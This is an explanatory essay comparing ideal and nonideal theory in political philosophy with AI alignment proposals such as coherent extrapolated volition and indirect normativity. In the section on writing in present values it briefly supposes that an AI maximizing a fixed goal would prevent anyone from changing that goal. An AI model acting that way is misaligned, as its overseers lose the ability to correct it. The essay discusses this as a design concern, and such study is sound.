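# Ideal and nonideal theory in political philosophy, applied to AI that computes idealized values

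## What ideal theory is, and what it means for an AI to compute reflection

Ideal theory is the part of political philosophy that describes a perfectly just society. Nonideal theory deals with the questions that come up because no actual society is perfectly just: which of two flawed arrangements is better, what reforms to pursue, and how people may respond to injustice. Philosophers disagree about whether ideal theory must be worked out before nonideal theory, and about whether nonideal theory needs it at all.

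A similar question has come up in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Some alignment writers propose that a very capable AI should work out what humans would value after better reflection than they have ever managed, and then act on the answer. These writers also apply a standard defined under ideal conditions to people living under actual ones, so the philosophers' arguments about perfect justice may be relevant to their proposal. How relevant those arguments are depends on what each side means by an ideal.

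Many scholars trace the philosophical debate over ideal theory back to Plato and Aristotle, but today's version is a response to the American philosopher John Rawls. *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory* (Barrett, 2026) surveys this debate. According to Barrett, it took off only in the mid-2000s, when Charles Mills attacked ideal theory as ideology and Amartya Sen called for comparing feasible options without any picture of perfection. Deliberative democrats, who want decisions to rest on discussion among citizens, have a parallel dispute over Jürgen Habermas's ideal of such discussion. Much of the vocabulary below comes from Barrett, who describes himself as a critic of ideal theory.

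### Rawls's distinction

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) divides the theory of justice into an ideal part and a nonideal part. In the ideal part, he assumes that everyone acts justly and that circumstances are reasonably good, and he works out the principles of a "well-ordered" society, one whose members share a public conception of justice and live by it. The nonideal part comes second. It covers adjustments to natural limits and historical accident, such as the lesser liberty of children, and questions about injustice, including punishment, just war, civil disobedience, revolution and compensation. Rawls concedes that the problems of injustice are the urgent ones that people meet in everyday life.

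Rawls gives an example of a problem in nonideal theory. Members of rival religious sects are collecting weapons and forming armed bands. The government makes it an offence to have weapons in one's house, and an owner who did not know they were there has no defence unless he can show that somebody else put them there. Such a law punishes people for things they could not help. Rawls thinks citizens might still accept it, if the penalties are mild, because they would lose more liberty in a civil war than under the law. Nobody would need to consider such a law in a society where everyone acted justly.

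Barrett finds six separate claims packed into Rawls's idea of ideal theory.

| Feature | What the theorist does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal justice | Describes perfect justice | Asks how a society free of all injustice would share out wealth, and leaves aside whether this year's budget is fairer than last year's |
| Abstract principles | States the principles that would govern major institutions, without designing the institutions | Calls for equal basic liberties, and leaves open whether parliament has one chamber or two |
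| Full compliance | Judges principles as if (almost) everyone accepted and followed them | Works out fair tax rates for a country with no tax evaders |
| Favourable conditions | Assumes that economy, technology and culture can support just institutions | Pictures a country that can afford courts and schools |
| Realistic conditions | Holds general facts about human beings fixed, and drops principles that could not last given those facts | Rules out a scheme that would collapse because people respond to pay |
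| Simplifying assumptions | Leaves out complications to make the work easier | Treats society as closed, with no dealings abroad |

Theorists make these assumptions for different reasons. Barrett reads full compliance as part of what perfection means, since a society in which people break just rules is to that extent less just. The assumption of favourable conditions limits where the theory applies. Theorists assume realistic conditions as a concession to what is feasible, and a closed society for convenience. Some critics therefore object that full compliance is far too hopeful, while others object that Rawls's realism excuses selfishness that people could overcome.

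Full compliance is the most contested of the six, and Valentini's *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (2012) uses three cases to show why. She imagines an unjust society in which a few people are rich and many are destitute. Sandra, who is rich, gives away her fair share, the amount that would end poverty if everyone else gave theirs, but the others give nothing. She could give much more at little cost to herself, and many people would think she should. Hugh campaigns for reform five hours a week, which is his fair share. The movement has too few people for his extra hours to help much, so perhaps he owes no more than five. Jason knows that a large protest would save an activist from unjust imprisonment, but also that nobody else will turn up. Protesting alone would only make him enemies, so it is not obvious that he owes even his fair share.

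So knowing what each person would owe in a just society does not settle what each owes in this one. Valentini doubts that any single principle covers all three cases and tentatively suggests that people should do what is reasonably within their power. The cases are stylized and rest on intuition. They count against deriving duties directly from the ideal, but they do not make the ideal useless, because each still begins from a fair share, which is an ideal notion.

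Valentini separates this dispute from two others that go by the same name. One is about how far feasibility should limit principles of justice, and the other is about whether a theorist has to describe an end state at all. To avoid the confusion, Barrett uses only the first row of the table to define ideal theory, as any theory that aims to characterize perfect justice. Whether to add the other assumptions depends, in his view, on what the theorist wants the ideal for. For example, a closed society may be a sensible assumption for someone judging a country's domestic institutions, but hardly anyone would want to bring one about.

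### What an ideal is for

An ideal can serve as a benchmark for ranking imperfect options. Barrett gives the example of a Charlie Chaplin look-alike contest, where a judge who has never seen Chaplin would not know how to rank the contestants. Rawls treats justice somewhat like this when he says that existing institutions are unjust to the extent that they depart from the ideal without good reason. He admits that he has no exact way to measure how far they depart from it and leaves this largely to intuition.

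An ideal can also be a target, a long-term goal for reform. Principles alone may be enough for a benchmark, but a theorist who sets a target also needs to give at least a rough outline of the institutions and some assurance that society can reach them. Rawls uses the ideal as a target when he allows a poor or badly placed society to give up part of its political liberties for a time, provided that the course it follows leads to conditions in which the restriction is no longer justified.

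An ideal can serve as a gauge by helping to settle which responses to injustice are permissible. Rawls associates civil disobedience with a nearly just society, and militancy with the belief that one's society is far from just. If he is right, protesters need some idea of perfect justice before they can know what means they may use. Barrett also counts how to acknowledge victims of injustice, and how much it is fitting to lament their situation, as questions for a gauge. He concludes that a conception of perfect justice sometimes helps with all three uses of an ideal, but that nobody has shown it to be necessary or especially good for any of them.

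Barrett notes that ideals have a fourth use outside political philosophy, as models to imitate. Some virtue ethicists hold that an act is right if an ideally virtuous person would do it. Some theorists of rationality describe a perfect reasoner who always revises beliefs as probability theory requires, and suggest that we should do the same. Barrett finds the standard objections to imitation compelling, though he does not defend them in detail. A person with perfect character never has to work on a bad temper or make amends for a broken promise, but other people often should. A moral code that would abolish violence if everyone followed it is no guide to someone under attack.

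### Computed reflection and the long reflection

Computed reflection is an AI's calculation of what people would value or choose after an idealized process of reflection that they have not carried out. Its best-known form is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, introduces the idea with an everyday example. A friend asks for orange juice and there is none, so you bring lemonade, because you judge that your friend would want it if they knew what you know. An AI would do the same on a vastly larger scale by working out people's idealized values, which are what they would want if they had more facts, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. The aim is to avoid having a powerful AI fix present values in place, since those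 values may be mistaken. The entry suggests that the ancient Greeks might have told a superintelligence to maximize glorious deaths in battle. People who would now write in "liberal democratic values" are in a similar position if further discussion would lead them to change the definition. The entry reserves the scheme only for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target, advises against trying it on a first system, and concedes that even a phrase like "know more" seems to have values built into it.

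People could instead do the reflecting themselves. EA Forum's *Long reflection* describes the "long reflection" as a hypothesized period in which humanity, having reduced the risk of extinction and comparable catastrophes to an acceptable level, puts off irreversible projects while it works out what is of value. Toby Ord suggests "centuries (or more)" for this, Hilary Greaves and colleagues mention tens of thousands of years, and William MacAskill suggests "perhaps" a million. If an AI instead predicts where such thinking would end, nobody has to live through it. That saves a great deal of time, but the result then depends on the prediction. People who actually reflect can also object along the way, or decide that the question was badly put. *Long reflection* also reports critics' objection that getting rid of nearly all existential risk would already take large and irreversible decisions,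 on matters such as space colonization and global governance. If so, humanity would have to make some of the choices that reflection was supposed to inform before the reflection began.

### A perfect society and a perfect procedure

Ideal theorists describe a perfect society, while designers of computed reflection describe a perfect procedure whose output an AI then follows. This is the main difference between the two subjects, and it changes how people can find mistakes. Rawls tests his principles against his considered judgements and revises each in light of the other. He treats the wrongness of slavery as fixed, so a theory that approved of slavery would be wrong for that reason. Readers can run the same test because the theory describes the society itself. With a procedure, they can examine only the specification, which might look entirely reasonable and still produce an appalling result.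 Somebody would then have to decide whether the procedure is flawed or the people appalled by its result are mistaken. Arbital mentions this problem. The scheme is partly meant to give programmers little opportunity to impose their own wishes, and letting them review the result restores some of that opportunity.

Rawls also uses a procedure, which makes the contrast less sharp. He derives his principles from the "original position", a hypothetical situation in which people choose the terms of their society without knowing their class, their talents or even their conception of a good life. He withholds this knowledge so that nobody can tilt the terms in their own favour. Computed reflection instead adds knowledge, including self-knowledge, and starts from each person's particular values. Another difference is that Rawls does the derivation himself, in prose, where a reader can dispute any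 step, and the result is a set of principles for people to discuss and adopt.

Rawls does allow one person to act on what another would choose if rational, but only under strict conditions. Such paternalism requires an evident failure or absence of reason and will, as with young children or the seriously injured. It must respect the principles of justice and follow what is known of the person's more permanent aims or, if these are unknown, an account of what anyone would need. The person's later agreement is not enough to justify it. Rawls imagines two believers of different faiths, both in full possession of their reason, and a psychological process that would convert each to the other's religion. Imposing the process would be wrong even though both would come to hold their new faith sincerely. Computed reflection would extend hypothetical choice to competent adults, well beyond the exception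 Rawls allows. Its defenders can fairly answer that bringing someone lemonade does not convert them, and that learning a fact is unlike undergoing a treatment. This answer is strong when the fact is about what a refrigerator contains, but weaker when the calculation predicts that a person would give up their religion.

Barrett warns against assuming that too much of the debate about justice carries over to other fields. In the philosophy of language, "nonideal" work usually means work that assumes background prejudice or inequality where older theories assumed harmony. "Ideal" there describes background conditions rather than a perfect version of a normative property, so he thinks arguments about perfect justice are at best tangentially relevant. Ethics and rationality are closer to justice because they do have perfect versions, the ideally virtuous person and the ideally rational one, and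 it makes sense to ask whether each can serve as a benchmark, target or gauge. Even so, Barrett says that importing the conclusions directly skips steps, particularly if the ideal has other roles in those fields.

Computed reflection belongs mostly with ethics and rationality, because it relies on a better-informed and more self-aware reasoner. The extra time to think is more like a background condition, so an argument that succeeds against one part of the specification may not apply to another. The objection to imitation needs the same care, because Arbital's formula concerns what improved people would want the AI to do for people as they are, which is closer to taking advice than to copying. For example, a man's idealized self, with perfect self-control, would not need a lock on the drinks cabinet but might well want one for the actual man.

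## The case for specifying the ideal first

Rawls held that ideal theory is the only basis for a systematic grasp of the more pressing problems of injustice. Critics reply that people were right to condemn slavery without any theory of a perfectly just society. Rawls's defenders accept this, but argue that in harder cases, where considered judgements conflict or give no answer, people need principles to decide which considerations matter more. If an injustice is a departure from a just arrangement, as Rawls thought, those principles have to come from an account of the just arrangement, so ideal theory has to come before nonideal theory.

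*The Value of Ideal Theory*, a chapter on Rawls's work, distinguishes two kinds of ideal theory. Ideal-content theory supplies criteria for telling whether an institution is perfectly just. Ideal-method theory reasons from assumptions that are false of the actual world, and the chapter defends it only within certain limits. Its example is strict compliance, the assumption that everyone follows the rules. Under that assumption, a theorist can ask how a society should distribute goods without also asking how it should punish people who take too much, which makes it easier to see that distributive and retributive justice are separate subjects. A reformer could accept that idealizing helps people think clearly and still see no use for a picture of the perfect society. The best-known argument that reformers need such a picture compares societies to mountains.

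### The mountain range

In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), the philosopher A. John Simmons complained that hardly anyone had carefully examined Rawls's distinction. Two of the largest then-recent books about Rawls mentioned it only in passing. Simmons defends ideal theory against an analogy of Amartya Sen's, and Wiens (2017) sets out the exchange in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*. Sen compares justice to altitude. He argues that we can tell which of two societies is more just without a theory of the perfect one, just as we can tell which of two hills is higher without knowing about the world's highest mountain.

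For Simmons, the purpose of nonideal theory is to find paths to perfect justice, which requires knowing roughly what perfect justice is. A reform that makes a society more just now may still lead it away from that goal, just as a climber who always walks uphill may end up on a lesser peak and have to descend before reaching the highest one.

Simmons's argument requires a rugged landscape with several peaks. Gerald Gaus, whose book on the subject Wiens discusses, points out that if the landscape has one peak, like Mount Fuji, every step upward leads toward the top and Sen's method is enough. To apply the landscape to societies, Gaus adds a horizontal dimension that places societies with similar institutions near each other. A country with unregulated markets lies fairly close to one that combines markets with redistributive taxes, and farther from one where the government plans production.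 A lesser peak is a society that no small change would improve, although a large change would.

Two features of social reform make such peaks likely. One is that reforms that each do good alone can do harm together. Suppose a country scores 50 for justice. More generous welfare programmes alone would raise its score to 56, and more open borders alone would raise it to 55, but both together would lower it to 42. The numbers are illustrative, but some people fear this outcome because they think the welfare programmes could not survive the number of new arrivals. A reformer who knew only that each policy was an improvement on its own would adopt both and leave the country less just than before.

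One reform can also block a later one. Suppose the fear is mistaken, and the two policies together would bring the country to 70. If the government opens the borders first, voters may become less willing to pay for welfare, so the second reform never passes and the country stays at 55. In the opposite order, it might have reached 70. Because opening the borders was an improvement, a reformer who looked only at the next step would have had no reason to refuse it.

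Reforms can clash, so a reformer has to consider whole packages of institutions. One reform can also block another, so the reformer has to consider the distant future as well. An account of the perfectly just society covers both. Simmons needs to claim only that long-term justice counts for something, not that present victims must always wait for it. If it counts at all, people need some conception of it to weigh against gains they could have now.

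The argument shows that comparing the next steps is not always enough, but it is less clear that we need to specify a perfect society. In the example, a reformer who knew the scores of the four possible combinations would choose well, and none of the four needs to be perfect. Gaus doubts that anyone can know enough about a distant ideal to use it as a guide. Wiens worries instead that philosophers who compare justice to altitude take a standard of justice for granted and neglect how anyone could justify ranking one society highest. His worry matters more for computed reflection. People who propose that an AI should work out idealized values are in a harder position than Simmons's traveller, because they also lack a standard for measuring how just a society is.

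### Knowing what justice is

Some philosophers defend ideal theory without claiming that it helps reformers. For G. A. Cohen, the question for political philosophy is "not what we should do but what we should ...", even when the answer makes no practical difference. He also holds that the most basic principles of justice do not depend on facts, so he would not reject them because no society could live up to them. David Estlund argues that it is valuable to understand important things, including justice. Nobody criticizes mathematicians or violinists for failing to reduce injustice. If philosophers had to choose whatever work reduces it most, he argues, moving to nonideal theory would not be enough, and they should probably leave for politics or activism. He also compares ideal theory to basic research in science, where people cannot tell in advance which results will be useful.

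Rawls would not have welcomed this defence, since he thought ideal theory deserves study because nonideal theory depends on it. The defence is also too weak to show that the ideal should come first, because truths about which of two flawed laws is fairer seem no less worth knowing. But it does answer the complaint that ideal theory is a waste of time.

Cohen's argument gives little support to an AI that acts on its answer about what people would value. If that answer is wrong, a powerful AI may reorganize people's lives around it, whereas a mistake in Cohen's theory of justice would only mislead his readers. Advocates of computed reflection therefore need something like Simmons's argument, which is about the outcomes people eventually reach.

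### Why not write in the values we have?

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, makes a similar argument, although he does not draw it from political philosophy. A machine that maximizes a fixed goal will prevent anyone from changing that goal, so if its programmers start it with a list of values, that list works like a reform that blocks all later ones. Yudkowsky complains that people keep proposing what he calls "Four Great Moral Principles" for AI without asking what would happen if the principles were wrong.

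Yudkowsky uses a simple sum to show how much a list of commandments would leave out. He supposes that human values can be written as separate components, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …, where x is a state of the world. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so he supposes there are 245 components. Programmers who write ten commandments give the AI at best ten approximations, V₁(x) to V₁₀(x). Some error comes from the differences between V₁ and U₁, but far more comes from U₁₁ to U₂₄₅, which the AI would disregard. It might, for example, keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. Yudkowsky admits that people do not run on utility functions, but his point does not depend on the formalism. Commandments work on a human student because the student already shares the teacher's emotions and fills in the gaps, which a machine does not do.

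Even a complete list would record only what people value now. Yudkowsky notes that many people still remember segregated buses, and he wonders which of today's normal practices will later be seen the way we now see slavery. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. He also thinks that programmers, whom he calls "ordinary shmucks", have no right to a larger vote on the future than anyone else.

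Another reason, from Arbital, is that people who disagree about values might still accept a common procedure. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron by a factor of a million would each be unhappy if the other wrote his own figure into an AI, and a figure halfway between would please neither. But both might accept an AI that weighs the evidence by the rules of probability and reports what it finds. The entry concedes that agreeing on a procedure is easier while nobody knows the answer, which makes the agreement look rather fragile. The comparison also assumes that people with different values are asking the same question, as the two scientists are, and the entry says this is unlikely to be true of everyone.

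### The clauses of coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it contains one. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. It is easy to find here because a Fred who knew where the diamond was would differ so little from the actual Fred. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to all of humanity and to questions that hardly anyone has thought about.

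| Clause | What the AI has to work out | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| "Knew more" | What people would want if they had the facts | Fred would ask for box B |
| "Thought faster" | What they would want after longer or better thinking | Someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would prefer a simpler way |
| "Were more the people we wished we were" | What they would want after changing the parts of themselves that they would like to change | Fred wants to kill Steve and says it would protect others. With less hatred in him, he would be horrified at the idea |
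| "Had grown up farther together" | How people would influence one another as they developed | A person who makes every decision alone in a padded cell is the wrong model |
| "Converges rather than diverges" | Which wishes the AI can predict, and which depend on choices still to come | Where humanity has yet to decide, the AI leaves the options open |
| "Cohere rather than interfere" | Where people's wishes agree, allowing for how strong and settled they are | A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity may outweigh a weak, confused one of 60% |
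| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Which of their desires people would want the AI to count | Before asking what Fred wants, the AI asks whether he would want a particular desire to count |
| "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Whether people would want a different procedure | The procedure can rewrite or replace itself |

The last two clauses look circular, because an AI needs a working procedure before it can find out which procedure people would want. Yudkowsky accepts this and asks programmers for a satisfactory "initial dynamic", a first procedure for extrapolating, which they could adjust over many years. It would work out what humanity would like to replace it with, which might be a constitution, a legislature, or no AI at all. This makes the programmers' task easier, since a flawed first version could correct itself. But Yudkowsky concedes that different satisfactory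 starting points might lead to different final definitions. If so, the programmers' choice of starting point would partly decide the outcome for everyone.

Three further terms describe how an extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can predict it with more certainty, your volition about the banana shows spread. A person who has not decided what kind of person to become has a lot of spread, because many later choices depend on that decision. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you did not get it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the result seemed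 obvious. At long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

Distance matters because Yudkowsky thinks people helping each other should rely only on short extrapolations. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should leave it there, since people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. Yudkowsky holds that an AI needs different precautions. The strongest is that a warning against an action needs less agreement than an instruction to act, and distance and spread weaken the warning more slowly. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp. An AI should not respond by filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

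These rules are provisional. Later in the same essay Yudkowsky moves the rules about agreement and influence out of the core proposal, because they might make it too hard to replace a poor first procedure with a better one. He also says he may scrap CEV altogether in 2005.

He is firmer about what should happen when extrapolation fails. If spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in an orderly way, and it must not guess. Arbital distinguishes local from general failure. If people agree that they do not want a machine to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them and not intervene over toppings. If it finds no agreement on anything, the programmers have probably defined volition badly and should rethink the definition. They could not safely do this many times, because after a dozen attempts the version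 that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws nobody could see.

A rule for combining wishes can also look fair but go badly wrong. In a note added in 2023, Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with finding such a case in a proposal where representatives of different views bargain, starting from a lottery that gives each participant an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose that 1% of participants sincerely want to make life hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. For everyone else, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. Getting nothing is worth 0, so the other 99% would do better to hand over the entire future than to let the lottery go ahead. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out the lottery as a starting point, and says that anyone who cannot reliably spot such a problem is not ready to build CEV.

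### From a description to a definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the wider strategy *indirect normativity* and discusses it at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The builders of an AI specify how to find the right standard and leave the AI to find it. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would probably judge most matters better than its makers, so they should leave it the judgements they are badly placed to make. CEV is one version of the strategy. Another tells the AI to do whatever is morally right, which could go against what everyone wants if morality turns out to be very demanding. Bostrom also considers a mixture in which the AI uses CEV to choose among morally permissible actions.

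All of these are descriptions in English. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had already taken up Bostrom's term in 2012 and sketched how to state such a goal mathematically. He starts with detailed data about a particular person's brain or behaviour. A formal rule that favours simple explanations of the data then picks out a model of how that person would respond to any input. The definition places this simulated person in a simple virtual world with an enormously powerful computer and as much time as they want. The person thinks, investigates, and writes down a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes. The AI's goal is to maximize whatever function the person would write.

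Nobody has to run the simulation, which would take far too much computation. The AI treats the result as an unknown mathematical quantity and estimates it, much as a mathematician can be confident that a huge number is even without writing out its digits. The AI could be fairly sure, for example, that the person would not give a high score to human extinction. Christiano lets the simulated person decide many of the matters that Yudkowsky specifies in separate clauses, such as how to learn more and whom to consult. That makes the definition simpler, but the result then depends heavily on whom the builders choose and how that person copes with such strange surroundings. Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

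His sketch does answer the objection that nobody can specify an ideal without already knowing what it contains. But an exact definition may still define the wrong thing. As Yudkowsky points out, a programmer could attach the label "volition-extrapolating" to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from its waving leaves.

### Asking an ideal adviser

Many objections to ideals are versions of the complaint that perfect people in a perfect world are poor guides for everybody else. The strongest reply comes from the moral philosophers Peter Railton and Michael Smith, who were writing about what is good for a person and what a person has reason to do.

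In 1986, Railton described a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie does not realize that he is dehydrated, and that milk would make him feel worse while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines a second version of him, Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, rather than what Lonnie-Plus would like to drink himself. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

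In a case Smith described in the 1990s, a man has just lost a humiliating game of squash and wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. A fully rational version of him would feel no such urge and would walk over to shake hands. But if the actual man gets that close, he will swing, so his fully rational self would advise him to smile and leave at once. Smith distinguishes this "advice" model from an "example" model, on which people should do what their fully rational selves would do in their own situation.

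An adviser of this kind can rank imperfect options. Shaking hands calmly would be best, but if the actual man cannot do it, the adviser can still tell him that leaving is better than staying and that staying is better than swinging. Similarly, in politics, fully informed versions of the people living among armed sects in Rawls's example might well advise them to accept the harsh law on weapons. They could also say which reforms conflict and in what order to make them, which is most of what Simmons's traveller wanted from a map. Arbital's version of CEV also follows the advice model.

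This reply requires the adviser to have detailed knowledge of actual conditions as well as good values. An AI that knew a great deal of moral philosophy but little about the armed sects would give bad advice. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI and ethics, doubts that there is a single right way to idealize a person, in which case Lonnie might have several advisers who disagree. Whether different people's advisers would agree with each other is a separate question. Smith thinks that fully rational people would converge on what to do in any given situation, while Railton's account works separately for each person and does not require convergence. CEV needs some convergence, though less than Smith expects. Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that there is one grand moral theory for everyone to find, and relies on whatever agreement there is.

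The adviser also changes what people have to specify first. They need to describe an ideal judge but may never need to describe a perfect society, because Lonnie-Plus could rank two flawed tax laws without describing a flawless one. Sen could accept much of such a ranking, but he would still ask why people need an ideal judge when they already rank some laws well themselves.

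## The case for comparing available options without an ideal

The economist Amartya Sen argues that people who want to reduce injustice have to compare the options open to them. A description of a perfectly just society is not enough to rank those options, and people can rank many of them without such a description. Sen set out this case against ideal theory in a 2006 article, *What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?*, and at greater length in *The Idea of Justice* (Sen, 2009). A short version is in a lecture, also called *The Idea of Justice* (Sen, 2008), which he gave in memory of Mahbub ul Haq, who launched the United Nations' Human Development Reports. Haq disliked talking about philosophy, so Sen tries to work out the philosophy behind his lifelong effort to reduce poverty, and he thinks the need to compare available options was part of it.

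### Why a perfect standard does not rank imperfect options

Sen compares the United States in 2007, when more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with a version of the country in which everyone was insured but every other problem remained. Neither is perfectly just, so a theory that only defines perfect justice would classify both simply as "not just", although hardly anyone would think them equally unjust.

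An ideal theorist could reply that the second country is closer to perfect justice. That is easy to see when two countries differ in only one respect, but most differ in several. Suppose one government censors the newspapers and another lets its poorest citizens go hungry. Neither would happen in a perfectly just society, but we cannot infer from this which country is further from it. To rank them, we have to decide which departures count, how to measure each one, and how to weigh them against each other. Even if we consider only liberty, there are many liberties and many ways to violate them. Sen concludes that we cannot get a ranking simply by identifying the ideal.

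Sen does not consider this an internal flaw in theories of perfect justice. He allows that some philosophers may have good reasons for asking only which arrangement is right, without ranking the others. But their theories do not help anyone who has to choose between two flawed countries.

Sen's other argument is that comparisons do not need an ideal, which he illustrates with mountains and paintings. Someone can prefer a Picasso to a Dali without knowing what the perfect picture would look like. Paintings are the closer analogy to justice, because height is a single quantity that surveyors can measure, whereas critics often disagree about paintings, and some pairs may have no order at all. Sen accepts that the same is true of justice, so he also has to explain how people can choose when they can rank only some of their options.

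### Three children and a flute

In Sen's best-known case, three children want the same flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is poor and has no toys, and Carla made it. According to a review in the magazine Eureka Street, a utilitarian would give the flute to Anne because she would put it to the best use, an egalitarian would give it to Bob, and a libertarian would let Carla keep it.

The three theories disagree even though nobody in the story is wrong about the facts. According to openDemocracy, Sen uses the case to show that several principles can pass a test of impartiality. Rawls thought that people in the original position would all choose his two principles of justice. Sen doubts this, because impartial people might disagree just as the three theories do. Gilardone (2019) stresses that Sen responds by looking for partial agreements rather than offering a superior theory of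 his own. People reach these agreements by comparing their arguments in public and considering the context and their society's current priorities.

Partial agreement can still rule out options. If a parent proposed to lock the flute in a cupboard, the utilitarian, the egalitarian and the libertarian could all object. The result is a *partial ordering*, which ranks some options and leaves other pairs unranked. Locking the flute away comes last, while the three ways of giving it to a child are unranked relative to each other. Sen argues that some pairs may stay unranked permanently, either because people can never get the information they need or because considerations conflict in a way that full information wouldn't resolve.

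He also denies that a series of comparisons must lead to a best option. We can be sure of finding one if there are finitely many options, we can rank every pair, and the rankings are consistent, so that A ranks above C whenever A ranks above B and B above C. Without these conditions, a society could keep removing injustices and never find out what perfect justice is.

### Choosing among four alignment targets

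The same reasoning can apply to an alignment target, which is whatever developers try to align an AI system to, such as a user's instructions, people's current preferences, a written set of principles, or idealized values. Suppose a committee has to choose among four targets, W, X, Y and Z. It scores each one on how safe it is if the developers specify it badly, how responsive it is to people alive now, and how much room it leaves for moral correction later. Higher scores are better. The scores are invented and do not describe actual proposals.

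| Target | Safety if badly specified | Responsiveness to present people | Room for moral correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| X | 5 | 6 | 5 | 16 |
| Y | 4 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |

The members accept the scores but disagree about how much each criterion matters. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the positive weights that a member gives to safety, responsiveness and correction. X then beats W by 3*a* + 3*b* + 3*c*, Y beats W by 2*a* + 4*b* + *c*, and Z beats W by *a* + 7*c*. All three margins are positive whatever the weights, so every member ranks W last. The committee can reject W without agreeing on the weights or imagining a perfect target.

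The other three are harder to rank because X is the safest, Y the most responsive and Z the easiest to correct. With equal weights, X wins by one point. A member who gives responsiveness four times the weight of each other criterion would choose Y, with 35 points against 34 for X and 24 for Z. Another member, who gives ease of correction double weight, would choose Z, with 24 points against 21 for X and 17 for Y.

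The committee could still settle on X with only a rough agreement about priorities, without exact weights. Suppose the members agree only that safety matters at least as much as responsiveness, and responsiveness at least as much as correction. X beats Y by *a* − *b* + 2*c*, which is positive because *a* is no smaller than *b*. X beats Z by 2*a* + 3*b* − 4*c*, which is also positive because neither *a* nor *b* is smaller than *c*.

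The example makes comparison look easier than it is, because the committee starts with agreed criteria and scores. If a member added animal protection as a fourth criterion, and W were the only target that met it, W might no longer come last. Members might notice such an omission by imagining either a perfect target or a terrible one.

### The redundancy objection

Now suppose the committee describes a perfect target and gives it 10 on every criterion. X falls short by 5, 4 and 5, or 14 in total. Z falls short by 15, Y by 16 and W by 23. The order is necessarily the same as before, because each total shortfall is 30 minus that target's total score. Giving the perfect target 12 on every criterion would not change the order either, so the committee gains nothing by including a perfect target.

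Barrett generalizes the point into a *redundancy objection*. Anyone who ranks societies by their distance from an ideal has to choose a measure of distance, and that measure already ranks them. For example, a theorist might say that a perfectly just society has no oppression and that other societies are less just the further they are from this. To apply this, the theorist has to work out how to add up different kinds of oppression. But then we can say that a society with less oppression is more just, without mentioning the perfect society. The theorist could instead measure how closely a society's institutions resemble those of the ideal, but a society can become less just as it comes to resemble the ideal more closely.

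David Wiens raises a similar objection about how theorists choose an ideal. On a plausible account, they compare several descriptions of a perfect society by how well each would realize basic values, such as freedom and equality, and pick the best. If they can use those values to compare imaginary societies, they can also use them to compare actual ones without first finding the ideal, which Barrett calls a "third wheel" in this exercise.

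Some ways of measuring distance do make the ideal matter. Suppose the committee squares each shortfall before adding them, so that large shortfalls count for much more than small ones. The totals are now 66 for X, 94 for Y, 99 for Z and 177 for W. Y has moved ahead of Z although the perfect target is the same, which illustrates Sen's point that an ideal does not determine how to measure distance from it. Moving the ideal also changes the result. If the perfect target had 20 for correction instead of 10, X would total 266 and Z only 219, so Z would rank first.

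The committee needs a reason to square the shortfalls. If the reason is that very low scores are especially dangerous, members can decide directly how much worse a 2 is than a 3. They do not need a perfect target to do this, so a defender of ideals could not use the squaring to show that the ideal is no longer redundant.

Barrett allows one exception, which he calls a "sweet spot", where the best amount of something lies between the extremes. A doctor cannot tell whether a temperature of 35°C is better or worse than one of 39°C without knowing what a healthy temperature is. How open an AI is to moral correction may seem to work the same way. An AI that nobody can correct keeps its makers' mistakes, but if anybody can correct it, people may persuade it to accept anything.

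The exception is narrower than this, because the middle has to be best even after we allow for trade-offs. The committee wants the AI to drop its mistakes and keep what it gets right. More of each is better, and the middle is only a compromise between the two aims. For justice to have a real sweet spot, a certain amount of oppression would have to be best, so that any less made a society worse. Barrett has never come across a plausible principle that implies this, though he does not claim to have proved that there is none.

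Barrett leaves ideals a smaller role. If a perfectly just society is one in which race has no influence on anyone's prospects, then any rule for comparing societies must put such a society at the top. This eliminates some rules, but many others remain, and they rank everything below the top differently. An imagined terrible society can also test rules, since the right rule must put it at or near the bottom. He thinks that ideals, dystopias, historical cases and science fiction can all help people test their standards, and that none of them has to come first.

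### What a theory of justice is for

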